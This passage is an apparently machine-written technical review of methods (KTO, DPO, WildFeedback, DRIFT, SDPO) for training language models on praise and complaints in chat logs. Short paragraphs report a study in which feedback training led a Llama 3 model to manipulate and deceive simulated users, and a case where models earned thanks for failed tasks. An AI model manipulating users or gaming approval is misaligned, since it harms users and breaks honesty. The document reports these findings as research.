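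- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β sets how quickly that curve flattens out.
- λD and λU are the weights of good and bad answers (D for desirable, U for undesirable), and λ is whichever of the two applies.

Suppose a praised email has 100 tokens and training makes each one 10% more likely. Then *r* is 100 × log 1.1, or about 9.5. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and *z*0 at 2, *v* is σ(0.75), or 0.68, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.32. If the user had rejected the email, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.68.

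The reference point pushes the model to raise the probability of good answers in particular. If the model had drifted so far in general that *z*0 had also reached 9.5, the loss on the praised email would be back at 0.5. Measuring *z*0 exactly would take too long, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, such as the landlord email prompt with a pasta recipe. It averages the change in probability across these pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative.

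KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. In DPO, the reference point for a good answer is the bad answer it is paired with. KTO uses *z*0 instead, so it can learn from unpaired answers.

KTO has two other properties that suit feedback from chat logs. Its weights can correct an imbalance between praise and complaints, and it can learn from a single answer per prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. With 15 complaints for every case of praise, as in Mixtral's output, each praised answer would count 15 to 22.5 times as much as a rejected one. In one of their tests, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model did better with KTO than with DPO even after they discarded 90% of the good answers. In another, they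 trained Mistral-7B with KTO on only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The model won 63% of comparisons with reference answers, against 60% after DPO on the full set, although the margins of error overlap.

KTO also largely ignores examples that are extremely hard for the model to fit, because its loss curve is nearly flat at both ends. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, at the risk of ignoring difficult but correct examples. It probably helps less when feedback detectors wrongly mark answers as rejected, because most of those answers are ordinary ones that KTO would not ignore. The labels in the KTO experiments were also cleaner than those from detectors, because they mostly came from datasets built to record which answers people preferred.

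(Binary Classifier Optimization, a later method, also learns from single answers. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), its loss is an upper bound on DPO's loss, so reducing it does part of DPO's work without pairs.)

### Adding the rejected answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied KTO to the Mistral-7B model they had already fine-tuned on praised answers. They took bad examples only from the two "make aware" categories, and used a sample of these to keep the numbers of good and bad examples balanced.

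The win rate over the untuned model rose by four points according to Eurus, three according to FsfairX and one according to GPT-4. (The paper's text gives the range as one to three points, but its results table shows one to four.) The researchers conclude that the complaints are useful, at least in some categories. The evidence for this is thin, because no human compared the answers and the KTO run also gave the model more training on praised answers, which could explain part of such a small gain. A run with the good and bad labels shuffled would have shown whether the labels mattered.

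A small gain is roughly consistent with the KTO paper, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training on preferences added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may also have limited the gain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used 0.0000005, as in most of the KTO paper's experiments, but that paper recommends a rate ten times higher in practice.

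### KTO on other models and logs

Liu and colleagues used KTO as a baseline for their own method. They collected praised and rejected answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M and, separately, from WildChat. On each set they trained two models, the base model Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, which was already trained as a chatbot. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench and on 500 questions from WildBench, where scores can be negative.

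| Model | Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| | WildChat | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| | WildChat | 5.08 | 11.7 |

Vicuna-7B's scores barely changed on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench with both sets. Mistral-7B improved in three of its four results and stayed the same in the fourth. Mistral-7B's best scores were still far below those it reached when fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen prompts (about 6 on MT-Bench and at least 49 on WildBench).

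Some of these changes are too small to interpret. Liu and colleagues report the average and spread of five runs for supervised fine-tuning, but only a single figure for each KTO result. The spread for Vicuna-7B on WildBench ranged from about 1.2 to 3.4 points. Its 1.7-point fall after training on WildChat could therefore be chance, but its 4.7-point fall after training on LMSYS-Chat-1M probably isn't.

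### Why the results differ

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Both found that training on logged chats with polarity labels improves an untuned Mistral-7B, and the random-chat comparison shows that most of such an improvement occurs without the labels. Only Liu and colleagues tested a model that could already chat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made all their comparisons with a base model, so their results can't show whether praise and complaints would improve a model that can already chat.

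The source of the logged answers explains much of the pattern. About half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna-13B, a larger version of Vicuna-7B, so the answers in them offer Vicuna-7B little that is new. WildChat's answers come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. This would explain why Mistral-7B gained about 31 points on WildBench from WildChat and almost nothing from LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildBench also takes its tasks from WildChat's users, so training on WildChat gave the model practice on similar requests.

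The two studies also prepared Mistral-7B differently before applying KTO. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first fine-tuned it on praised answers, while Liu and colleagues list the base model as their starting point and mention no such step. Without that step, the model would have to learn both how to chat and which answers to prefer from KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters performed as well without this first step, but they don't claim this for smaller models.

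Wrong labels are a likely reason Vicuna-7B got worse. In one of two sets of test results, Liu and colleagues' detector was wrong about most of the praise and complaints it reported. If those results are right, most of the "rejected" answers were ordinary ones, and KTO would have trained the model to avoid them. The rejected set also covers all four negative categories, including requests for clarification, where the answer may have been mostly right. A base model can still gain from such data because it learns the form of a chat. Vicuna-7B already knew that form, so it had only the labels to learn from.

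Even correctly detected feedback can be misleading. Some users praised models for harmful answers. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues added a filter for complaints that reflect personal taste, and it removed more than half of the complaints. Without such a filter, training with KTO treats the answers that drew those complaints as bad for all users.

### Learning from praise without a stronger model

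In both studies, a model learned from answers that other models had written, so the effect of the feedback is hard to separate from distillation. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by training a model only on its own behavior and a few games between people. Instead of a public log, it used a game in which a person sees ten abstract shapes and describes three to five of them, over several messages, to a model that must select them. People naturally write things like "good" or "try again" as they play. After each round of games, the original version of the same model, IDEFICS2-8B, read the transcripts and labelled each of the game-playing model's moves by the person's reaction. The researchers then retrained the game-playing model on the labelled moves.

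The study compared three methods: fine-tuning on approved moves only, KTO, and a simple form of reinforcement learning with a small penalty for rejected moves. Fine-tuning on approved moves did best. Over six rounds, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%. The original model played again in the last round and succeeded in 33% of games, so the rise wasn't simply due to players getting better at the game.

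KTO came last. One version got worse after the first round and began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". The researchers suspect that KTO works poorly with repeated retraining, which neither of the chat studies attempted. They also found that rejected moves seemed to "confuse the learner" in general. Rejecting a move, like rejecting an email, rules out one option among a very large number without indicating a better one.

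The game shows that users' approval can improve a model without help from a stronger one, but it was much easier to learn from than a public log. Every game had a single correct solution. The labels were also more reliable, since the player had been dissatisfied less than 10% of the time when the labeller marked a move as approved. Moving on to the next shape also counted as approval, whereas a user who moves on in a chat log may be satisfied or may have given up.

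Repeated training on approval is also risky in open conversation, where people can approve of answers that are bad for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), several rounds of KTO on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings led a Llama 3 model to manipulate its simulated users. According to the paper, flaws in the feedback caused this, and other training methods would probably have the same effect.

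## Building preference pairs from complaints

Training on praised and rejected answers ignores most of the information in a complaint, such as that the tenant's email should be about the boiler. For WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues used this information to have a model write a better answer, then paired it with the answer that drew the complaint. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, built pairs from the same complaints without using a stronger model to write the better answers.

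Both groups' models scored higher on benchmarks after training, but in both cases models trained on data without user feedback improved nearly as much.

### From a complaint to a pair

The main version of WildFeedback uses GPT-4o, which the paper calls GPT-4, at almost every step:

1. GPT-4 labels the user messages in WildChat and finds those that express dissatisfaction (DSAT).
2. The researchers cut the conversation just before the answer that caused the dissatisfaction. Everything up to that point becomes the prompt.
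3. GPT-4 summarises the user's preferences in full sentences, based on the feedback.
4. GPT-4 answers the prompt with this summary as its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), along with a request to keep the response safe. This becomes the preferred answer.
5. The logged answer becomes the rejected one.

The tenant's first complaint gives one pair. Her question about the deadline gives another if GPT-4 labels it as dissatisfied.

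| | "No, it's the boiler, not the radiator" | "By when should he reply?" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Her opening request | The conversation up to her rephrased request |
| Summary | The user wants the email to be about the boiler. | The user wants the email to include a deadline. |
| Rejected answer | The radiator email | The four-sentence email without a date |
| Preferred answer | A new email about the boiler | A new short email with a deadline |

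The summary matters much more in the deadline pair than in the boiler pair. The tenant's opening request already mentioned the boiler, so GPT-4 would almost certainly have got it right without a summary, and the complaint only helps to find a bad answer. The prompt in the deadline pair doesn't mention a deadline, so a model trained on that pair learns to guess that someone writing to a landlord will want one. That guess is helpful if most people want a deadline, but not if this was one tenant's preference.

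This procedure produced 20,281 pairs. The other version of WildFeedback is on-policy, meaning that the model being trained writes both answers. It writes the rejected answer from the prompt alone and the preferred answer with the summary as its system prompt. The logged answer is not used, so no user saw the answer that the model learns to avoid.

The researchers made on-policy versions for three small open models: Microsoft's Phi 3, Meta's LLaMA 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2. These models often failed to follow the summaries. In samples of 500 pairs, GPT-4 judged that the preferred answer suited the user better in only about half of the small models' pairs, compared with over 70% of GPT-4's own pairs. The researchers discarded the on-policy pairs that failed this check, which left between 9,194 pairs (Phi 3) and 11,509 pairs (Qwen 2) per model.

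They kept all of GPT-4's pairs, so in up to 30% of them the "preferred" answer may be no better than the rejected one. Jin and colleagues, who also rewrite answers after complaints, discard any rewrite that scores below the original. The summary may also be wrong if GPT-4 misread what the user wanted. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) tries two alternatives to the summary, giving the rewriting model either the user's next message or the user's own account of why the answer disappointed them.

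### How DPO learns from a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one pair as follows:

```
loss = −log σ( β · (r_w − r_l) )

r_w = log [ π(y_w|x) / πref(y_w|x) ]
r_l = log [ π(y_l|x) / πref(y_l|x) ]
```

- *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one (*w* for winner, *l* for loser).
- π (the model in training), πref (its frozen copy) and σ are the same as in KTO.
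- *r_w* and *r_l* are KTO's *r* for each of the two answers.
- β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. With a small β, it can move further before a pair stops having much effect.

Both *r* values start at zero, so the loss starts at −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises *r_w* to 5 for the boiler email and lowers *r_l* to −5 for the radiator email. With β at 0.1, as in both projects, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31.

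Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step's strength is proportional to σ(β · (*r_l* − *r_w*)), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 in the example. This value would be 0.73 if the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

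The formula comes from reinforcement learning with a reward model. That method looks for a model whose answers earn a high reward *R*, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. The best possible model under this penalty satisfies:

```
π(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp( R(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

so:  R(x,y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)
```

*Z*(*x*) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would take a great deal of computation, but DPO doesn't require it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, people prefer *y_w* to *y_l* with probability σ(*R_w* − *R_l*). *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers, so it cancels out of the difference, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. The language model effectively acts as its own reward model, so the reinforcement learning step is unnecessary.

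The derivation assumes that people compared the two answers. In WildFeedback, the user saw at most one of them, and the other is treated as better only because a model wrote it to fit a summary of the complaint.

DPO also works best when the frozen copy resembles the model that wrote the answers. If it doesn't, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Shi and colleagues fine-tune for one pass through the data and then run DPO for another. Their first attempt used a higher learning rate, and within a few dozen steps the models stopped producing sensible text.

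### Benchmark results

For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on pairs built from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose prompts come from existing instruction collections. They made two versions, neither of which uses feedback from users. In the GPT-4 version, GPT-4 wrote two answers to each of 20,000 of these prompts and picked the better one. In the on-policy version, the model being trained wrote five answers to each prompt, GPT-4 picked the best, and one of the other four, chosen at random, became the rejected answer.

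In the table, LC is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Training data | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | None | 24.3% | 17.4% | 15.4% | 7.32 |
| | WildFeedback, on-policy | 29.0% | 27.1% | 30.1% | 7.42 |
| | UltraFeedback, on-policy | 27.2% | 25.9% | 28.7% | 7.40 |
| | WildFeedback, GPT-4 | 34.9% | 36.6% | 32.4% | 7.75 |
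| | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 32.5% | 38.4% | 30.5% | 7.68 |
| LLaMA 3 | None | 22.9% | 22.6% | 20.6% | 7.10 |
| | WildFeedback, on-policy | 30.1% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 7.15 |
| | UltraFeedback, on-policy | 28.8% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 7.04 |
| | WildFeedback, GPT-4 | 34.2% | 42.8% | 32.9% | 7.57 |
| | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 32.2% | 43.2% | 32.6% | 7.49 |
| Qwen 2 | None | 28.7% | 26.0% | 24.9% | 7.55 |
| | WildFeedback, on-policy | 42.6% | 34.4% | 36.1% | 8.02 |
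| | UltraFeedback, on-policy | 38.3% | 34.2% | 29.2% | 7.72 |
| | WildFeedback, GPT-4 | 39.4% | 33.5% | 27.9% | 7.60 |
| | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 40.6% | 32.5% | 27.6% | 7.66 |

Training on either version of WildFeedback raised every score. Shi and colleagues write that models trained on WildFeedback "consistently outperform" those trained on UltraFeedback, and they do in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Three of the five exceptions are raw win rates for Phi 3 and LLaMA 3. The UltraFeedback models probably scored higher there because their answers were longer, since correcting for length reverses the order each time. The other two are the length-controlled win rate and MT-Bench score of Qwen 2 trained on the GPT-4 version.

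Many of the differences are small. The paper gives one result per model, and chance can easily move a win rate by two points on tests of 500 or 805 prompts. WildFeedback's lead is clearest for Qwen 2 trained on the on-policy version, which scored 4.3 points higher than its UltraFeedback counterpart on AlpacaEval 2 (LC) and 6.9 points higher on Arena-Hard.

### GPT-4's answers or users' feedback

Some of the gain from WildFeedback's GPT-4 version probably comes from distillation, which doesn't require complaints. The UltraFeedback scores indicate roughly how much. The next table gives the gain over the untrained model on AlpacaEval 2 (LC), in percentage points.

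| | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | WildFeedback, GPT-4 | UltraFeedback, on-policy | WildFeedback, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA 3 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 13.9 |

With GPT-4's answers, Phi 3 and LLaMA 3 made about 80% of their gains without any user feedback, and Qwen 2 did slightly better without it. The remaining gain of about two points may not come from complaints, because WildFeedback's prompts are real requests, often with several earlier exchanges, and average 929 tokens against 159 for UltraFeedback. A test of the feedback alone would have GPT-4 answer the same WildChat prompts without the summaries, but Shi and colleagues don't report one. They also report no scores from before the DPO step, so their results don't show whether the rejected answers helped.

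There is reason to think that the rejected answers matter less. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the two sides of the pairs separately. Improving the preferred answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also derive the model that DPO would ideally produce, assuming that the two answers in a pair are independent:

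π(*y*|*x*) ∝ πref(*y*|*x*) · [ π_w(*y*|*x*) / π_l(*y*|*x*) ]^(1/β)

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities that an answer *y* appears as a preferred or a rejected answer, respectively. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the frozen copy, π_l and πref cancel, and the trained model imitates the preferred answers. In WildFeedback's GPT-4 version, GPT-4o wrote all the preferred answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote most of the answers in WildChat. A model trained on these pairs would probably learn to write more like GPT-4o, whatever the users had said.

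The on-policy version is a fairer test because the small model writes both answers. GPT-4 still writes the summaries and filters the pairs, but it also has a role in the UltraFeedback control, where it chooses the preferred answers. WildFeedback scores 1.3 to 4.3 points higher than the control for all three models. This is the paper's best benchmark evidence that complaints help, though most of it comes from Qwen 2, and the prompts still differ.

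### Checklist-guided evaluation

Standard benchmarks use a judge's general idea of a good answer, which may not match what a particular user wanted. Shi and colleagues found in their own data that when GPT-4 wasn't given the summary, it often preferred the answer a model wrote without guidance to the one written to fit the user's wishes.

The judge, GPT-4, therefore receives the summary of preferences as a checklist, along with the conversation and two answers. It analyses both answers and decides whether one is much better, one is slightly better, or they are equal. Its instructions are to use the checklist as a guide but also to consider other qualities.

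The test set has 540 items from users and conversations that don't appear in the training data. To make the test reflect what most users want, the researchers sorted the prompts and preferences into 70 clusters and picked the ten items with the most typical preferences from each. They then removed duplicates and nonsensical tasks.

The table shows the lead of WildFeedback-trained models on this test, in percentage points (comparisons won minus comparisons lost).

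| | Over UltraFeedback, with checklist | Over UltraFeedback, without | Over untrained model, with checklist | Over untrained model, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3, GPT-4 version | 13.5 | 5.7 | 29.1 | 18.3 |
| LLaMA 3, GPT-4 version | 12.8 | 6.7 | 30.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 2, GPT-4 version | 10.5 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 23.1 |
| Phi 3, on-policy | 22.6 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| LLaMA 3, on-policy | 19.6 | 8.4 | 21.3 | 24.4 |
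| Qwen 2, on-policy | 19.7 | 15.7 | 45.8 | 23.7 |

WildFeedback is ahead in every comparison, and the checklist increases its lead over UltraFeedback each time. For the GPT-4 version, the leads without the checklist are small enough that any one of them could be due to chance.

The test suits WildFeedback models particularly well. GPT-4 wrote the checklists the same way it wrote the summaries behind the training data, and the selection favors the most common preferences, which those models were trained on most. That fits the researchers' aim, but it makes the test weak evidence that the models would satisfy users elsewhere. If the models had mainly learned to meet the preferences on the checklists, using the checklist should also increase their lead over the untrained models. It does so in only three of six cases, which suggests that part of the improvement is more general.

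Six annotators checked the judge by applying the checklists to 200 conversations. GPT-4 agreed with them 57% of the time, and they agreed with each other 63% of the time. The published kappas (0.37 and 0.44) imply that chance alone would produce agreement about a third of the time. GPT-4 is almost as reliable as a person at a task that people don't do very reliably. Random mistakes should largely cancel out over 540 items, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for GPT-4's own style, would not. The annotators also worked from GPT-4's summaries, so their agreement isn't evidence that the summaries correctly described what the users wanted.

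### DRIFT

Wang and colleagues use the logged answers that drew complaints as rejected answers, and the model in training writes the preferred ones. Each round has three steps:

1. For each complaint, the current model writes a fresh answer. It sees the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve on the old answer.
2. The fresh answer becomes the preferred one, and the logged answer stays as the rejected one.
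3. The model trains on these pairs with DPO for one pass, and the updated model begins the next round.

Nobody checks that the new answer is better, but it usually should be. On WildBench, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of the study's two main models, scores 48.7, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 30.0.

Before the first round, the model trains on 491 pairs in which a user complained about an answer and was then satisfied with the revised one. Wang and colleagues call this the warm start. They then compare DRIFT with two other methods that build new pairs in each round:

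| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Written by the current model after seeing the complaint | Logged answer that drew a complaint |
| SPIN | Logged answer that satisfied the user | Written by the current model |
| Iterative DPO | Written by the current model after seeing the complaint | Written by the current model without seeing the complaint |

(This form of iterative DPO is close to on-policy WildFeedback, but without the filter.)

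The results below show performance after the second round. SPIN, iterative DPO and the first DRIFT row used about 4,000 examples each, while the last row used all of the roughly 11,000 complaints. WB is the WildBench score. Raw and LC are percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | 7B: WB | 7B: raw | 7B: LC | 14B: WB | 14B: raw | 14B: LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5 | 48.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 | 55.1 | 36.7 | 43.6 |
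| Warm start only | 49.1 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 54.9 | 40.3 | 45.8 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 20.6 | 29.0 | 44.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 56.6 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 43.8 | 41.5 | 57.6 | 46.8 | 43.5 |
| DRIFT, all complaints | 51.7 | 46.6 | 42.7 | 58.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 |

DRIFT had the highest WildBench scores, and its 14B model, using all complaints, scored above GPT-4o-mini (57.1). Over five rounds, DRIFT's 7B model peaked at 52.5 in the fourth and fell to 51.2 in the fifth, while the other two methods peaked in the first. DRIFT's answers to the same prompt also varied more and still scored well.

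Wang and colleagues write that DRIFT beats both alternatives on all metrics, but iterative DPO has higher AlpacaEval 2 scores with the 14B model. With all complaints, DRIFT raises the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about nine points for both models, but it raises the length-controlled rate by only 3.0 points for the 7B model and 1.4 for the 14B model. The 7B model had made most of its AlpacaEval 2 gain by the end of the warm start. With Gemma-3-12B, a stronger model from Google, the WildBench score rose from 60.8 to 61.7 in the first round and fell back to 60.9 in the second.

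### The argument about vanishing gradients

Wang and colleagues explain DRIFT's advantage in terms of the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step. If both answers in a pair come from the same source, the pushes towards one and away from the other cancel out on average, and the model stops learning. They argue that this happens in SPIN because the model learns to imitate the praised answers until its own are indistinguishable from them. In iterative DPO, both answers come from the improving model and can become too similar. DRIFT avoids this because its rejected answers come from the log and don't change, while the preferred ones improve.

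The DRIFT paper proves a lower bound on the average size of the method's gradients. If at least a share *p* of the pairs have a DPO weight of τ or more, and the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs differ by at least Δ on average, then the average size is at least β · τ · *p* · Δ.

However, the proof doesn't show a difference between DRIFT and SPIN. It concerns the average size of the steps for individual pairs, while the corresponding result for SPIN concerns the size of the average step. Individual steps can be large and still cancel out, so the minimum could hold for SPIN as well. The proof also assumes that enough pairs remain unlearned, which is the point in question.

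The 7B model lost almost 11 points on WildBench in two rounds of SPIN. Vanishing gradients don't seem to explain this loss either, because a model that had stopped learning would keep its score. A simpler explanation is that SPIN trained Qwen2.5 to imitate logged answers that were worse than its own. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw a similar fall when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the answers in WildFeedback.

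### Whether DRIFT needs the complaints

DRIFT works about as well without complaints from real users. Wang and colleagues also ran it on UltraFeedback, using answers that GPT-4 had rated poorly as the rejected ones. After two rounds, the 7B model scored 50.3 on WildBench and the 14B model scored 59.3, compared with 51.7 and 58.3 when trained on complaints.

The content of users' complaints also made little difference. In another test, the 7B model wrote its fresh answers from the original prompt, without seeing the complaint or the instruction to improve. It scored 51.0 on WildBench, compared with 51.7 when it saw both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from pairing fresh answers with real rejected ones.

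That leaves the possibility that complaints help by identifying bad answers. The researchers could have tested this by using logged answers that nobody had complained about as the rejected ones, but they report no such run. GPT-3.5 Turbo is so much weaker than Qwen2.5 that its ordinary answers might have worked almost as well as the ones that drew complaints.

The formula from Pan and colleagues suggests the same thing. If the preferred answers come from the frozen copy, training moves the model away from whatever makes the logged answers different from its own, including style as well as real mistakes. On WildBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers are about half as long as the untrained 14B model's, and after two rounds of DRIFT on all complaints, the 14B model's answers were 22% longer.

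The 491 warm-start pairs are the only ones in either project in which users reacted to both answers. Training on them raised both models' length-controlled win rates by just over two points but barely changed their WildBench scores.

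## Learning from the user's next message by self-distillation

The methods described so far must first find the feedback, and detectors make many mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues skip this step. They show a model the user's next message, whatever it is, and recompute the probability the model assigns to each token of its previous answer. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that the message made less likely and raises that of the others.

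The method, called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), does not need a stronger model as the teacher. The same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the user's next message in its prompt, and the student learns from it.

Four models scored higher on most benchmarks after this training, usually by small margins. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) later found that the same method made two models worse, while a version that first sorts the feedback by type improved them.

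### How the method works

Each training example consists of a conversation *x*, the answer *y* and the user's next message *o*. The model calculates the probability of every token in *y* twice. The first time, its prompt is the conversation alone. The second time, the prompt also contains *o*, introduced as a future user message, with the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt". The log of the ratio between the two probabilities is the token's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for how much better or worse a choice was than expected:

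```
A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]
```

Here *y_i* is the token at position *i*, and *y_<i* is the part of the answer before it. The model only scores an existing answer, which is much faster than writing a new one.

The loss compares the two sets of probabilities at every position, over all the tokens the model could have written there:

```
loss = Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y_<i) )
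```

The bar over the second π means the teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each training step. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore the user's message.

For a chatbot in use, one round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers the conversation so far, and the training program stores the probability of each token.
2. The user writes another message. If the user leaves instead, there is nothing to learn from.
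3. The program adds this message to the prompt and has the model rescore its answer.
4. The program updates the model to reduce the loss, and the updated model writes the next answer.

In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a shortcut that needs only the advantage of the token actually written at each position. They prove that this gives the same training step on average, provided the model wrote the answer itself.

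*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, called SDPO, and used it mainly for tasks such as programming, with error messages in place of a user's reply. On a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses only pass or fail results. Error messages are more reliable than users' replies, though, because a program that divides by zero really is wrong. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies a related idea to personal agents and extracts an evaluative signal and a directive one from each user's reply.

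### A worked example

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for only YES or NO as the answer. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
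| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The comma has by far the most negative advantage, about −2.5, because a correct answer would have ended after "YES". Once the answer has reached "YES, water", the complaint barely affects which word comes next. Training therefore mainly discourages the model from continuing after "YES". KTO would treat the whole answer as bad, including the "YES".

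The full loss also accounts for the model's alternatives. Suppose its only alternative to the comma was to stop. Without the complaint, the probabilities are 0.6 for the comma and 0.4 for stopping, and with the complaint they are 0.05 and 0.95. The loss at this position is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.95), or about 1.1. Moving probability from the comma to stopping would reduce the loss.

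If the user had instead asked, "What is 27\*4?", that message would contain no information about how to answer the question about water. The comma's probability might go from 0.60 to 0.59, an advantage of −0.02, and the model would hardly change. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this pattern in 24 examples scored by Qwen3-8B. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had large negative advantages. When the next message was unrelated, advantages were close to zero throughout. A change of topic sometimes slightly raised the probability of tokens that the model had been unsure about, as if moving on were a weak sign of approval.

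SDPO therefore performs part of a detector's task without labels. But these examples are illustrative and don't measure how often the model misreads a message, whereas precision and recall measure this for the detectors.

### Which messages give a useful signal

A user's next message can be relevant to an answer without showing that the answer was wrong. If the tenant changes her mind and writes "Actually, make it Monday", the model will assign "Friday" a much lower probability on rescoring, and training will discourage a reasonable choice.

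A model can also learn the wrong thing from a user's thanks. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on its own attempts at tasks, choosing those that simulated customers seemed to approve of. In one test, the customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, and in 80% of the chosen attempts the model had failed but the customer had thanked it. SDPO uses a different training step, but it can't check whether a user's thanks are justified either.

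Complaints that name the mistake probably give the clearest signal. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested the token-level signal on wrong solutions to logic and maths problems, with the errors marked. They measured whether the teacher's probabilities changed more just after the first error than after correct sentences in the same solution, and expressed the difference in standard deviations of the signal after those correct sentences.

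When Qwen3-1.7B had the correct solution in its prompt, the extra change at the error was close to zero, between −0.17 and +0.14 on the three sets of problems. When it had a critique that quoted and explained the errors, the extra change was between +0.75 and +0.99. GPT-5.2 wrote these critiques from the same correct solutions. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error takes reasoning, which a model doesn't do when it only scores text.

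The reply "No, it's the boiler, not the radiator" resembles such a critique because it identifies the wrong word, whereas "That's incorrect" would leave the model to find the error itself. The resemblance is loose because few users quote and explain every mistake the way GPT-5.2 did, and emails have fewer clear-cut errors than maths.

### The link to the user's hidden reward

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a user has some reward *r* for each answer, which training should raise. Kleine Buening and colleagues connect SDPO to this idea with two assumptions:

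```
p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) · exp( r(x, y, o) ) / Z(x, y)

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)
```

The first assumption is about the user, who tends to choose next messages that bring a high reward. *p*(*o*|*x*) is the probability of a message before taking the answer into account, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second is about the model, which is supposed to treat the next message as evidence and update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. For a whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might send, this gives:

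```
average of log [ π(y|x,o) / π(y|x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)
```

Kleine Buening and colleagues interpret this as SDPO implicitly maximising the user's reward, while calling the assumptions idealised. The result is weaker than that interpretation suggests, because *Z* depends on the answer. In DPO, the corresponding term is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels out. In SDPO, if the user preferred one answer to another by an amount that didn't depend on their next message, *r* and log *Z* would both rise by that amount and the signal wouldn't change.

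The right-hand side is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. It measures how much the messages that follow this answer differ from the messages the user might send in general, so an answer that always drew the same unusual complaint would score highly.

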